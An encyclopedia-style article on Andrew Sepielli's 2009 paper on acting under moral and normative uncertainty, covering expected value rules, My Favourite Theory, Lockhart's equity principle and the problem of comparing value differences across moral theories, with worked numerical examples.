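# Andrew Sepielli's "What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do" (2009)

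## The question the paper asks and the work it built on

*What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do* (2009) is a paper by the philosopher Andrew Sepielli on normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one has reason to do that would remain even if one knew all the non-normative facts. Most of the literature deals with one kind of it, moral uncertainty. Sepielli holds that someone who is normatively uncertain should weigh the odds and the stakes, much as a sensible person does when unsure of the facts, and he offers a way of comparing the stakes. The paper is a chapter in the fourth volume of *Oxford Studies in Metaethics*. It dates from the end of his doctoral studies at Rutgers University, and according to his CV, he began teaching at the University of Toronto the same year.

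A shopper deciding whether to buy pork may know how the pig lived and died, what it could feel, how her purchase would affect the shop's next order and how much she would enjoy the meal. She may still not know what to do, because she is unsure how much a pig's suffering matters compared with her own pleasure, and learning more facts about pigs won't resolve that uncertainty.

In his 2018 chapter *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli describes a 1-in-1000 chance that a massive asteroid will hit the Earth in 20 years and wipe out humanity. For a million dollars we could build a device to push it off course, but we have to build it now. The only uncertainty is about the asteroid's path, not about what matters. Sepielli takes it as obvious that we should build the device, even though there is a 99.9% chance of wasting the money. He then asks whether the same kind of reasoning applies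 to morality. If it does, a moral claim that may well be false could still rightly guide the shopper, because ignoring it would be so bad if it were true.

Cases like the shopper's are common, and some have much higher stakes. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do. It would make people alive now somewhat poorer and people in the future better off. The ministers still don't know whether to introduce the tax, because they don't know how to weigh one group's interests against the other's.

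### Credence, value and two senses of "ought"

A credence is a degree of belief, which philosophers write as a number between 0 and 1. Sepielli admits that far more people would object to giving utilitarianism (roughly, the view that one should produce as much well-being as possible) a 35% chance of being true than to assigning credences about asteroids or elections. Part of the discomfort is about precision, which is easily addressed by using a rough range instead of a single figure. The deeper worry is that a basic moral claim, if true, is true necessarily, so its probability ought to be 1 or 0. Treating the numbers as credences avoids this problem because credences measure a person's confidence, and people obviously do hold moral views with middling confidence.

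They probably should, too. MacAskill and colleagues point to psychological research in which people who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time, and they expect us to be overconfident in ethics as well. (Nobody can check this directly, for want of an answer key.)

It is less clear whether people should go by their actual credences. A Nazi's great confidence in the moral view behind his crimes doesn't excuse them, and in the 2018 chapter Sepielli concludes that blame depends on how well-grounded the confidence is. He prefers there to speak of "epistemic" probabilities, which people express when they say that a claim is probably true, as opposed to the credences they report when they describe their own state of mind. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether to use the credences people have or the ones they ought to have, and say their account works either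 way.

To find an action's expected value, take each situation the agent might be in, multiply the value the action would have there by the credence that the situation is the real one, and add up the results. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, has a medical example that he takes over from Frank Jackson. A doctor, Susan, thinks it equally likely that her patient Greg has condition X or condition Y, and she has no way to find out which. Drug A cures X completely but kills a patient who has Y. Drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost cures either condition. If death scores 0 and a full cure 100, the sums come out like this:

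| | Greg has X (0.5) | Greg has Y (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug B | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If drug B instead only partly relieved the disease and scored 40 in both columns, the order of the drugs would stay the same. If Greg has X, A still beats B and B beats C, and if he has Y, C still beats B and B beats A. But B's expected value would drop to 40, below the other two, so an expected value maximizer would now gamble on A or C.

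A ranking isn't enough, because expected value depends on value differences, that is, on how much better one action is than another. Doubling every score in the table and adding ten still leaves B ahead, because the gaps keep the same proportions. MacAskill and colleagues call a scale with this property an interval scale. The freedom to pick a unit is harmless as long as all the numbers come from one outlook. But the shopper's numbers come from two outlooks, one on which pigs matter a great deal and one on which they hardly matter, and doubling the numbers on only one of them could change what she should buy. Sepielli's method of comparison is meant to deal with that problem.

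If Greg in fact has condition Y in the original table, then in one sense Susan ought to give him drug C, since it would cure him. Philosophers call this the objective "ought". It isn't much use to Susan, who can't tell that C is the cure. Given what she believes, giving him C would be reckless and B is the rational choice, even though she knows that B is not the best drug for him.

In *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, Sepielli illustrates the same ambiguity by asking whether the San Francisco 49ers should have drafted Tom Brady in 2000 instead of Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played in a regular-season game for them. Given how Brady's career went, they clearly should have. But 198 players were drafted before him, and the answer is much less obvious based on what the teams knew at the time. Philosophers disagree about whether "ought" has several senses here or whether one of them is the true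 one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2024 entry, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, mostly avoids that dispute, but it distinguishes what an agent ought to do given her beliefs from what she ought to do given her evidence. It also treats what morality requires of an uncertain person as a separate question from what it is rational for her to do.

Sepielli (2009) asks what it is rational for an agent to do when she doesn't know what she objectively ought to do. His title sounds paradoxical because it uses "what to do" in both senses, first the rational and then the objective. A good answer can therefore recommend an act that is objectively second-best. If the shopper leaves the pork on the shelf and pigs in fact don't count morally, she has given up a nice dinner for nothing, but she may still have chosen rationally. MacAskill and colleagues use "appropriate" for a similar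 idea, defining it by what a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs would prefer. Some philosophers accept that factual uncertainty affects what someone ought to do, but deny that moral uncertainty does in any interesting sense of "ought".

### Earlier answers

Catholic theologians debated moral uncertainty centuries before analytic philosophers did. The casuists, who worked out how moral rules apply to particular cases, had rules for acting in moral doubt called "reflex principles". The best known is probabilism, which Bartolomé de Medina set out in his 1577 commentary on Aquinas. As Sepielli reports it, probabilism holds that an act is not formally sinful if there is a "reasonable probability" that it is permitted. In the seventeenth century the Jesuits defended permissive rules, while the Jansenists, a stricter Catholic movement, held that one must avoid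 any act with even a small probability of being wrong.

Neither side of the theologians' debate, at least as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, considers how serious the possible wrong is. Both would treat a small chance that an act is a petty fault the same as an equal chance that it is a grave crime. The theologians also wanted to settle when a person is to blame, whereas Sepielli says that he and most contemporary writers on the subject are chiefly concerned with guiding action. This difference matters because people can only guide their actions by a principle they accept, while a principle about blame can apply even to someone who doubts it or has never heard of it.

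Philosophers returned to the question towards the end of the twentieth century, often in work on abortion. This revival includes James Hudson's "Subjectivization in Ethics" (1989) and a 1996 article by Edward Gracely, who thought that the judgements of different ethical theories can't be compared and that one should follow the theory one finds most credible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sustained attention to the problem began with Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Lockhart argued for maximizing "expected moral rightness", using a principle that gives every moral theory an equal stake in each decision.

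Sepielli entered the debate with a review of that book in *Ethics*, *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006). He found the book generally convincing but objected to treating the stakes as equal across theories, since a decision may be momentous on one theory and minor on another. He also asked how Lockhart's framework could represent theories that give some considerations absolute priority over others, or that recognize good acts beyond the call of duty. In "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism", published in the next issue of *Ethics*, Jacob Ross also defended an expected value approach and looked for common ground between theories in the values they share.

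### What Sepielli added, and how later writers use the paper

By 2009, philosophers had already published the idea that a morally uncertain person should consider both how likely a moral view is to be true and how much is at stake if it is, as well as the worry that stakes on different views may not be comparable. Sepielli adopted both. One of his additions was to change what the person's credences are about. Lockhart's agent divides her confidence among whole moral theories, while Sepielli's divides it among practical comparatives, which are claims that one action is better than, worse than or equal to another, according to an AI-generated abstract of Sepielli's paper in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography.

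This seems closer to how people doubt. The shopper may be fairly confident that buying lentils is better than buying pork and have no opinion about utilitarianism. It would be odd to require her to work out a complete ethics and assign it a probability first. The contrast with theories is easy to overstate, though, because MacAskill and colleagues let their "theories" be partial, or even single considerations such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Sepielli also used theories when he restated the 2009 method in 2018.

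The paper also added a worked-out procedure for comparing value differences. An agent who is unsure how to rank one pair of actions is usually sure how to rank many others, and Sepielli proposed using that settled ranking as a common measure. The agent connects the disputed actions to the ranking through practical conditionals, which are beliefs about where those actions would fall in it if a given comparative were true. Sepielli thus tried to derive the comparison from what the agent already believes, rather than impose a rule about stakes on the theories from outside, as Lockhart had.

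Sepielli's Rutgers dissertation, "*Along an Imperfectly-Lighted Path*" (2010), extends and revises the paper. In it he argues for the expected value rule at length and returns to the comparison problem, adding an account of what degrees of value are. He also considers what an agent is obligated to do under normative uncertainty, and what it is rational to do when one is unsure about the rules for handling that uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both refer readers to its pages on the casuists for the history.

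The 2009 paper was early in a very small field, but it was not the first. Lockhart's book is nine years older and Ross's article three years older, and both contain the expected value idea. As late as 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that deal with the topic at length.

Later writers tend to name Lockhart, Ross and Sepielli together. MacAskill cites all three, along with Alexander Guerrero and Graham Oddie, as philosophers who had recently suggested that there are norms for acting under normative uncertainty. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, finds the view she attacks in Ross and Sepielli, and lists Lockhart's position as a related one that her argument can also target.

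The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 2009 paper for two things. It lists the paper among defences of maximizing expected value under moral uncertainty, after Lockhart and Ross and before two works from 2020. It also cites the paper, with a 2018 article by Christian Tarsney but without the works by Lockhart and Ross, as a source of the "common ground" approach, which looks for points on which rival moral views agree and measures their disagreements from there. The second credit is more distinctive, though Sepielli has since accepted that his own version of the approach fails.

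## Choosing by expected value instead of by the most probable view

Sepielli's 2009 rule is to choose the action with the highest expected objective value. The calculation works as it did for Susan's drugs, except that practical comparatives take the place of Greg's two possible conditions:

EOV(A) = p(C₁) × v(A, C₁) + p(C₂) × v(A, C₂) + … + p(Cₙ) × v(A, Cₙ)

EOV(A) is the expected objective value of action A. C₁ to Cₙ are the comparatives, no two of which can be true together. p(C₁) is the agent's credence in C₁, and v(A, C₁) is the objective value of A if C₁ is true.

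Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that A is better than B by 1 unit, and a credence of 0.3 that B is better than A by 5 units. A's expected value minus B's is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so it is rational for her to choose B even though A is probably better.

If B would be better by only 2 units, A's lead becomes 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and she should choose A. She thinks A is 7/3 times as likely as B to be better, so B has the higher expected value only if the gap in its favour is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times the gap in A's favour. If her credence that A is better were 0.99, the gap in B's favour would have to be more than 99 times as large.

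So the rule needs the relative sizes of the gaps in value, but the claim that A is better than B doesn't specify them. Sepielli calls the task of finding them the Problem of Value Difference Comparisons.

### The argument from factual uncertainty

The main argument for weighing stakes in this way is an analogy:

1. When someone is unsure only of the facts, a small chance of a grave wrong can outweigh a large chance of a slight gain.
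2. Nothing in that reasoning depends on the uncertainty being factual.
3. So when someone is unsure about morality, a small chance of a grave wrong can also outweigh a large chance of a slight gain.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of seatbelts, which people wear even though they think a crash is very unlikely. Sepielli uses an asteroid example to make the same point.

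Premise 2 is more contentious, and those who think moral uncertainty has no bearing on what one should do reject it. MacAskill supports it by changing the case of Susan, the doctor, so that her uncertainty is moral instead of medical. She now has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same condition: Greg, who is human, and two chimpanzees. The whole vial would cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. If she splits it, Greg recovers almost completely and the chimpanzees recover halfway. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as ours. A full cure is worth 100 for any patient who counts. (MacAskill's own table puts giving Greg everything at 0 if chimpanzees count equally, but that seems to be a slip, since Greg still counts on that view.)

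| | Chimpanzees don't count (0.5) | Chimpanzees count equally (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| All to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Splitting the drug isn't the best act on either view, so Susan would never choose it by following the more probable view, whatever her credences were. Yet it is at most one unit short of the best, and MacAskill thinks either of the other choices would be morally reckless. The case is persuasive, but it is also convenient that Susan's two views differ only about chimpanzees, which makes it natural to let a human cure be worth 100 on both. As Sepielli points out, factual cases like the asteroid come with a more or less common scale, and there may be none when the uncertainty is about fundamental morality, which is the most important way the analogy could fail.

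Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, draws a more cautious lesson from a similar pair of cases. In the first, a man has a pill that might relieve someone's mild pain but might be a lethal poison, and given his uncertainty, it is better to withhold it. In the moral version, he knows the pill can relieve either a person's mild pain or an animal's much greater pain, but is unsure how much animals matter. Riedener initially treats the question of which option is better as open, and notes that we are less used to making judgements of this kind.

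Makins credits a further argument, from simplicity, to William MacAskill and Toby Ord. We use the same decision theory for the weather and for elections, so anyone who wants a separate one for morality needs to justify it.

Even if premise 2 is true, the conclusion is only that stakes matter, and many rules take account of stakes. Suppose a safe option is worth 4 units whichever moral view is true, while a risky option is worth 5 on a view with credence 0.8 and 1 on a view with credence 0.2. The risky option has an expected value of 4.2, so an expected value maximizer takes it. A more cautious agent might maximize the expected square root of value, which is about 1.99 for the risky option and 2 for the safe one, so she would choose the safe one. Both agents would wear seatbelts and build the device to deflect the asteroid.

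Sepielli's 2018 chapter therefore leaves open whether the right rule is expected value or a more risk-averse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even orthodox expected utility theory doesn't settle the matter, because an option's utility could be any increasing function of how choiceworthy it is. The analogy does support using the same rule for both kinds of uncertainty, whichever rule that is.

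### My Favourite Theory

The obvious alternative to choosing by expected value is to do whatever is permissible on the moral theory one has most credence in. Lockhart disparagingly named this rule My Favourite Theory. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014, but Gustafsson rejected it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022).

Acting on the most probable view fits the way many people already try to live. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and act accordingly, without hedging against the chance that they've picked the wrong theory. The rule also avoids the hardest problem for expected value, because it doesn't require comparing stakes across theories.

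Defenders of following the single most probable theory also claimed that it protects the agent from "value pumps", in which a series of choices, each approved by her rule, leaves her worse off by her own standards. The rule of doing whatever is most likely to be right, which Gustafsson and Torpman call My Favourite Option, does not protect her. An agent might divide her credence equally among three theories, which rank A above B above C, B above C above A, and C above A above B. Comparing the options in pairs, she'll find that A is probably better than B, B probably better than C, and C probably better than A, so she might pay for a series of trades that returns her to the option she started with. This can't happen if she sticks to one coherent theory.

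The standard objection is that My Favourite Theory ignores stakes. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in Theory 1 and 0.4 in Theory 2. A risky option is worth 5 on Theory 1 and 1 on Theory 2, and a safe option is worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory requires the risky option, even though its expected value is 3.4 and the safe option's is 4. Defenders reply that this objection begs the question, because saying that more is at stake on Theory 2 means comparing the two theories' units, and they deny that anyone can do this without being arbitrary.

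That reply worked until Gustafsson found a version of the objection that doesn't require comparing values across theories. In this version, the agent starts with equal credence in the two theories. She knows that a new paper argues strongly for one of them and that reading it will raise her credence in that theory to 0.6, but she doesn't know which theory it is. If the paper supports Theory 1, she'll face the choice just described. If it supports Theory 2, she'll face the mirror image of that choice, in which the risky option is worth 5 on Theory 2 and 1 on Theory 1. Under My Favourite Theory, she should take the risky option in either case.

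If Theory 1 is true, then given her credences there is a 0.6 chance that the paper favours it, so the expected value of her plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always playing safe would give her 4. The calculation is the same if Theory 2 is true, so she can see in advance that her plan has a lower expected value than playing safe on every theory she takes seriously.

She could avoid the trap by settling on a plan at the start and sticking to it, but then she would be ignoring moral evidence she acquires along the way, and Gustafsson sees no reason to give the starting point such authority. He gets the same result in a longer case where the choices she faces don't depend on what she reads. Expected value maximizers avoid the trap as long as they keep the same exchange rate between theories throughout, even if the rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson concludes that expected value may still be the best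 approach we have. This is a limited endorsement, since someone with a ridiculous exchange rate would avoid the trap too.

Choosing by the most probable view also raises the problem of how to count theories. Say someone has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 60% in a rights-based view that comes in two equally likely versions. Her most probable theory is the rights-based view if the versions count as one theory, but utilitarianism if they count as two. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ.

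MacAskill's counterexample to following the most probable view is an agent who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so she divides her credence among many versions, giving each less than she gives utilitarianism. The rule therefore requires her to follow utilitarianism, even when every version of prioritarianism opposes what it recommends.

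Gustafsson answers with a dilemma. If the complaint is that the agent should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which is vulnerable to value pumps. If the complaint is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, there is a correct way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. This is ingenious, but nobody has supplied the correct grouping, and meanwhile the agent follows a theory she considers almost certainly false. Maximizing expected value avoids this problem, because splitting a theory into versions that give the same values divides its credence among them and leaves each option's expected value unchanged.

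### Expected choiceworthiness and Riedener's axioms

Later literature usually calls the expected value rule "maximize expected choiceworthiness". MacAskill and Ord defended it in *Why Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness?*, much of which went into the 2020 book by MacAskill and colleagues. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, which can include duties and rights as well as good results. The formula has the same form as Sepielli's but uses whole theories instead of practical comparatives.

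Makins illustrates choosing by expected value with a lottery winner who wants to give her money away. She has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, on which giving to a highly effective malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving to her family scores 10. She has credence 0.6 in a view that gives weight to special obligations, on which the charity scores 40 and her family 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for her family, so she should give to the charity. Under My Favourite Theory, she should give to her family, because the second view is more probable.

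MacAskill and colleagues treat maximizing expected value as the default and depart from it when the theories being considered don't provide the information it requires. Riedener tries to derive the rule from independently plausible conditions, which would justify using the expectation instead of some more cautious function of the same numbers. His thesis deals only with uncertainty about axiology, the part of morality concerned with which options are better than which. Its main theorem is that expected value maximization follows if the ranking of options under such uncertainty meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a Pareto condition.

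The axioms are the standard ones behind expected utility theory. Among other things, they require that

- if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity);
- mixing two options with the same chance of the same third option doesn't change their order (independence);
- no outcome is so good or so bad that every chance of it, however small, decides the matter (continuity).

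The Pareto condition is roughly that two options are equally good overall if they are equally good on every view one takes seriously, and that one option is better overall than another if it is at least as good on every such view and better on some.

The Pareto condition is very hard to reject. The other axioms are more open to dispute, and continuity will trouble anyone who has some credence in absolute prohibitions. The theorem also assumes that the rival axiologies are precisely comparable. Riedener doubts that they always are and extends the result to cases where they are only partly comparable.

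Gustafsson objects that many different sets of overall judgements meet the conditions, each with its own weights for the rival theories, and that the choice among them looks arbitrary. He also reports the complaint that this approach requires us to supply the overall judgements we wanted a theory of moral uncertainty to provide. The axioms constrain how a person's judgements fit together, but someone who has no idea whether to give to charity or to her family can't work out the answer from them.

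### Theories that only rank options

Calculating an expected value requires numbers, and some moral outlooks don't supply any. Makins's example is the Ten Commandments, which don't rank breaking the Sabbath against coveting a neighbour's wife, let alone measure how much worse one is than the other. Other theories, which MacAskill calls merely ordinal, rank options without measuring the differences between them. If such a theory puts A first, B second and C third, the scores 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent it equally well, but the choice of scores can change which option has the highest expected value.

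MacAskill answers by treating the theories as voters. In his version of the Borda rule, an option's score on a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds the results. Suppose she has credence 0.55 in a theory that ranks A above B above C, and 0.45 in one that ranks B above C above A. A scores 2 × 0.55 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.2. B scores 0 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 and wins because neither theory ranks it last, whereas My Favourite Theory would pick A.

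This allows for some compromise between theories, but when there are only two options, the Borda rule picks the one that is more likely to be better. It therefore recommends the risky option in both of Gustafsson's choices, which leads to the same bad result as My Favourite Theory.

### When one theory swamps the rest

The lottery winner should give to the charity if her credence in the impartial view is 0.4, and she should still do so if it is only 0.02, because the gap between her options is 990 on that view and only 20 on the other. With a large enough gap, a theory she is almost certain is false could determine what she should do. Makins calls this "swamping" and describes it as the other side of sensitivity to stakes. Anyone who wants a small chance of grave wrongdoing to count against eating meat has to accept that an even smaller chance of something worse could count for more.

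If an option is infinitely good on one view and infinitely bad on another, its expected value is undefined, so the rule yields no verdict. This problem differs from swamping, where the rule yields a verdict that is hard to believe.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. A tiny probability of an astronomically good outcome can dominate an ordinary expected value calculation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a difficulty for consequentialists, their opponents and the morally uncertain. Swamping is therefore a weak reason to treat moral uncertainty differently, though it may be a good reason to doubt expected value in both cases.

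Makins proposes that the lottery winner ask how much she would desire each option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns it. Her desires will reflect a compromise between morality and her other concerns, including self-interest. Perhaps, if the impartial view were true, she would want to give to the charity with strength 30 and to her family with strength 10, and if the other view were true, these strengths would be reversed. Weighted by her original credences, the charity then gets 18 and her family 22. The huge gap disappears because her desires don't grow in proportion to the values on each theory. Makins argues that this also removes the need to compare theories directly, since all the numbers measure one person's desires, and that it allows for outlooks like the Ten Commandments.

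The drawback is that the rule's answer depends on how much the agent cares about morality. Someone who would hardly mind doing something even if it were gravely wrong gets little reason from the rule to avoid that risk. Makins accepts that the agent's own ends matter here because he treats the question as one of instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people's choices serve their ends. MacAskill and colleagues ask instead what a morally conscientious person would prefer. If such a person's desires grow in proportion to the moral stakes, the swamping returns.

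## Comparing how much is at stake on different moral views

The Problem of Value Difference Comparisons is hard because ordinary moral theories don't contain the information the shopper needs to compare the stakes. A utilitarian can tell her how much better it is to save two lives than one, but utilitarianism doesn't settle whether that difference is larger than the difference between keeping and breaking a promise on a Kantian view. Sepielli likens the problem to comparing how well off two people are if well-being consists in getting what one prefers, since each person's preferences rank only her own options.

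Some philosophers think we can't compare how much is at stake on different moral theories. In 1989 James Hudson imagined an agent who is unsure whether only pleasure or only self-realization has value. She is certain that one of the two is worthless, so she can't believe in any exchange rate between them, and Hudson concluded that she had no way to hedge. MacAskill, who quotes this argument, thinks the sceptics generalize from too few examples. People often compare stakes across theories, as when someone remarks that if Peter Singer is right, her duties to the global poor are much stronger than she had thought. Tarsney's example in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* is that killing an innocent person seems more wrong on Kantianism than preventing $1,000 of damage to a rich man's car is right on utilitarianism. If such claims can be true, we still need to know what makes them true and how anyone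 could tell.

### Lockhart's equity principle

The case in Sepielli's 2018 chapter is close to the shopper's. An agent is certain that buying factory-farmed meat does a little good, because it slightly raises farm workers' wages. But she suspects that mistreating animals is morally equivalent to mistreating people, so that buying the meat would be as bad as paying for terrible cruelty to human beings. She is confident about how three other actions compare:

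- A: harmlessly raising the wages of unskilled workers
- B: buying an alternative to factory-farmed meat
- C: subsidizing cruel treatment of human beings

A is slightly better than B, and B is much better than C. Suppose the differences are 1 unit and 20 units, respectively. Suppose she has credence 0.9 that buying the meat is morally equivalent to A (the harmless view) and 0.1 that it is morally equivalent to C (the cruelty view).

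When Sepielli took up the problem, the existing answer was Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. It assigns the same degree of rightness to every theory's best option in a situation, and likewise to every theory's worst. (If a theory says all the options are equally right, they all count as maximally right on it.) If the agent's only options are the meat and the alternative, each view ranks one best and the other worst. Since her credence is 0.9 in the view that favours the meat and 0.1 in the other, she should buy the meat. With two options, the principle always favours whichever is more likely to be better, so differences in stakes have no effect in the very cases that made them seem important.

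Now suppose she could also do C, which she would never dream of doing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the values become:

| | Harmless view (0.9) | Cruelty view (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the meat | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B: buy the alternative | 0.952 | 1 | 0.957 |
| C: subsidize cruelty to humans | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The alternative ranks higher only because an appalling third option is available. Sepielli (2013) raises four objections to the principle in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*. One is that the ranking of two actions shouldn't depend, as it does here, on what else is available. Another is that the principle assigns values inconsistently. With two options, a gap of 1 on the harmless view counts for as much as a gap of 20 on the cruelty view, but with three options, it takes a gap of 21 on the harmless view to match the same 20.

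The inconsistency can also lead an agent into a course of action that is worse than another on every theory she takes seriously. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in one theory, T, and 0.4 in another, U. In her first choice, between two options, she follows the principle and takes the one that is better on T, gaining 1 unit on T and losing 10 on U. Her second choice includes an option that is disastrous on T but not on U. This widens the range of values on T, so the other differences on T count for less, and under the principle she must now give up 2 units on T to gain 1 on U. If the values add up across the two choices, she has lost 1 unit on T and 9 on U compared with choosing the other way both times.

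Sepielli's remaining objection is that the principle is arbitrary. Lockhart defended it as a way of treating moral theories fairly, but Sepielli points out that theories can't be treated fairly or unfairly. Sepielli also considered a version that equalizes the best and worst conceivable actions instead of the best and worst available ones. This stops the comparisons from shifting between situations, but Tarsney notes that it doesn't work for most forms of consequentialism, because on them there is no best or worst conceivable action.

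MacAskill objects to comparing theories by the shape of their scales alone. A utilitarian who used to count only human welfare and now also counts animals' should presumably think that people matter as much as before and that the world contains more value than she had realized. If every theory has the same amount at stake overall, she has to conclude that people matter less. When there is no fact about how theories compare, MacAskill does accept a variant of Lockhart's principle, but only as a reasonable way of deciding. It equalizes the variance of the theories' values (how spread out they are) instead of the range.

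### The method of background rankings

Sepielli calls solutions like Lockhart's "exogenous", or imposed from outside. They make what someone should do depend partly on which recipe for comparison a philosopher happened to choose, which seems irrelevant. His own 2009 method works like this in the meat case:

1. The agent starts from her background ranking, which she accepts whichever disputed comparative is true. Here it puts A above B by 1 and B above C by 20.
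2. She identifies the disputed comparatives. Either buying the meat is better than buying the alternative, or it is worse.
3. She links each comparative to the ranking with a practical conditional. If buying the meat is better, it is equal to A. If it is worse, it is equal to C.
4. She reads off the gaps. The meat is better by 1 if the first comparative is true and worse by 20 if the second is.

The expected value of buying the meat minus that of buying the alternative is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so she should buy the alternative. She should do so whenever her credence in the cruelty view is above 1/21 (just under 5%).

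This procedure is attractive because the agent only has to know what the disputed act would be like if it were wrong, and people often have such thoughts.

The AI-generated abstract of Sepielli's paper lists extensions to several comparatives, several conditionals, several background rankings, and rankings that are only "partially cocardinal". The first two might work as follows. Suppose the agent's ranking also includes D, cheating a worker out of some wages, which is 5 units worse than B. If she has credence 0.7 that buying the meat is equal to A, 0.2 that it is equal to D and 0.1 that it is equal to C, its expected lead is 0.7 − 1 − 2 = −2.3. If she instead has credence 0.1 that buying the meat is worse than the alternative, but is evenly split between two conditionals, one placing it at D and the other at C, the average gap is 12.5 and the expected lead is 0.9 − 1.25 = −0.35.

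The other two extensions deal with less orderly beliefs. An agent might have a settled ranking of harms to workers and another of broken promises, but no settled view of how to combine them. "Partially cocardinal" seems to describe rankings that match in the relative sizes of some gaps but not others.

### Ord's objection

But a background ranking fixes only the proportions between gaps. If we multiply every gap on the harmless view by 10, A beats B by 10 and B beats C by 200. B's lead over C is still 20 times A's lead over B, and every other ratio on the harmless view stays the same, as do the agent's ranking and her practical conditionals. Yet the expected lead of the meat is now 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7, so she should buy it.

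The 2009 method rules this out by assuming that when the proportions match, the gaps themselves are the same size. In MacAskill's formulation, where V₁ and V₂ are the values on two theories:

If [V₁(A) − V₁(B)] / [V₁(B) − V₁(C)] = [V₂(A) − V₂(B)] / [V₂(B) − V₂(C)], then V₁(A) − V₁(B) = V₂(A) − V₂(B).

The "if" part concerns ratios within each theory, while the "then" part compares sizes across theories, so the first does not entail the second. One could perhaps adopt the rule as a convention, but it also produces contradictions. Sepielli credits this objection to Toby Ord, who raised it in a personal communication in 2008, and to Brian Hedden. MacAskill also credits Ord and gives his own example.

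Annie and Betty have each lived for 16 years and will live for 9 more if they get a drug. A decision-maker can save both, either one, or neither. She is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism, on which a life is worth its length in years, or a form of prioritarianism on which it is worth the square root of its length. On each theory, saving both instead of just Annie is as big an improvement as saving Annie instead of nobody. Because this ratio is the same on both, the method treats the gaps as equal in size across the two theories. Saving Betty as well as Annie adds 25 − 16 = 9 units on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 unit on prioritarianism, so 9 utilitarian units equal 1 prioritarian unit.

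Charlotte and Doreen have each lived for 64 years, and the drug would give them 9 more as well. The same reasoning applies, but the result is different:

| Life extended | Utilitarian gain | Prioritarian gain | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 16 to 25 years | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| From 64 to 73 years | 9 | 0.544 | 16.5 |

(MacAskill rounds 0.544 to 0.5 and gets about 18.) The two exchange rates can't both be right, and the method gives no reason to prefer either.

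The difference between the two exchange rates can change what someone should do. Suppose a decision-maker thinks the two theories are equally likely and can give either 9 more years to a 16-year-old or 12 more years to a 64-year-old. Helping the older person is better by 3 units on utilitarianism, while helping the younger one is better by about 0.28 units on prioritarianism. At the first exchange rate, the prioritarian difference equals 2.5 utilitarian units, which is less than 3, so she should help the older person. At the second, it equals 4.7, so she should help the younger one.

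Using only one background ranking at a time would avoid the contradiction, but someone would have to choose the ranking, and the step from equal proportions to equal sizes would still be unexplained. MacAskill and Tarsney both report that Sepielli withdrew the method in his 2010 dissertation because of this objection. In the 2018 chapter, he writes that the method "will not work".

In the dissertation, Sepielli also suggests that certain paradigm acts, some acceptable and some heinous, might define a unit of value for all theories, much as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. MacAskill replies that theories differ too much for this, since the gap in value between listening to music and killing for fun will be very different for an egoist and a utilitarian. Sepielli also considered measuring gaps by how strongly the agent would be disposed to blame someone if a given theory were true.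 But the agent might not be inclined to blame people, or, as MacAskill suggests, she might find a theory so depressing that she would hardly be disposed to do anything if it were true.

### Versions of theories

In the 2018 chapter, Sepielli returns to the meat case and asks what the agent has in mind. He imagines a university student who has never thought seriously about factory farming, then learns about its methods and begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. She thinks factory farming might be very bad, so she holds the badness of cruelty to humans fixed across the two possibilities. It would be bizarre for her to conclude instead that cruelty to humans might not be so bad.

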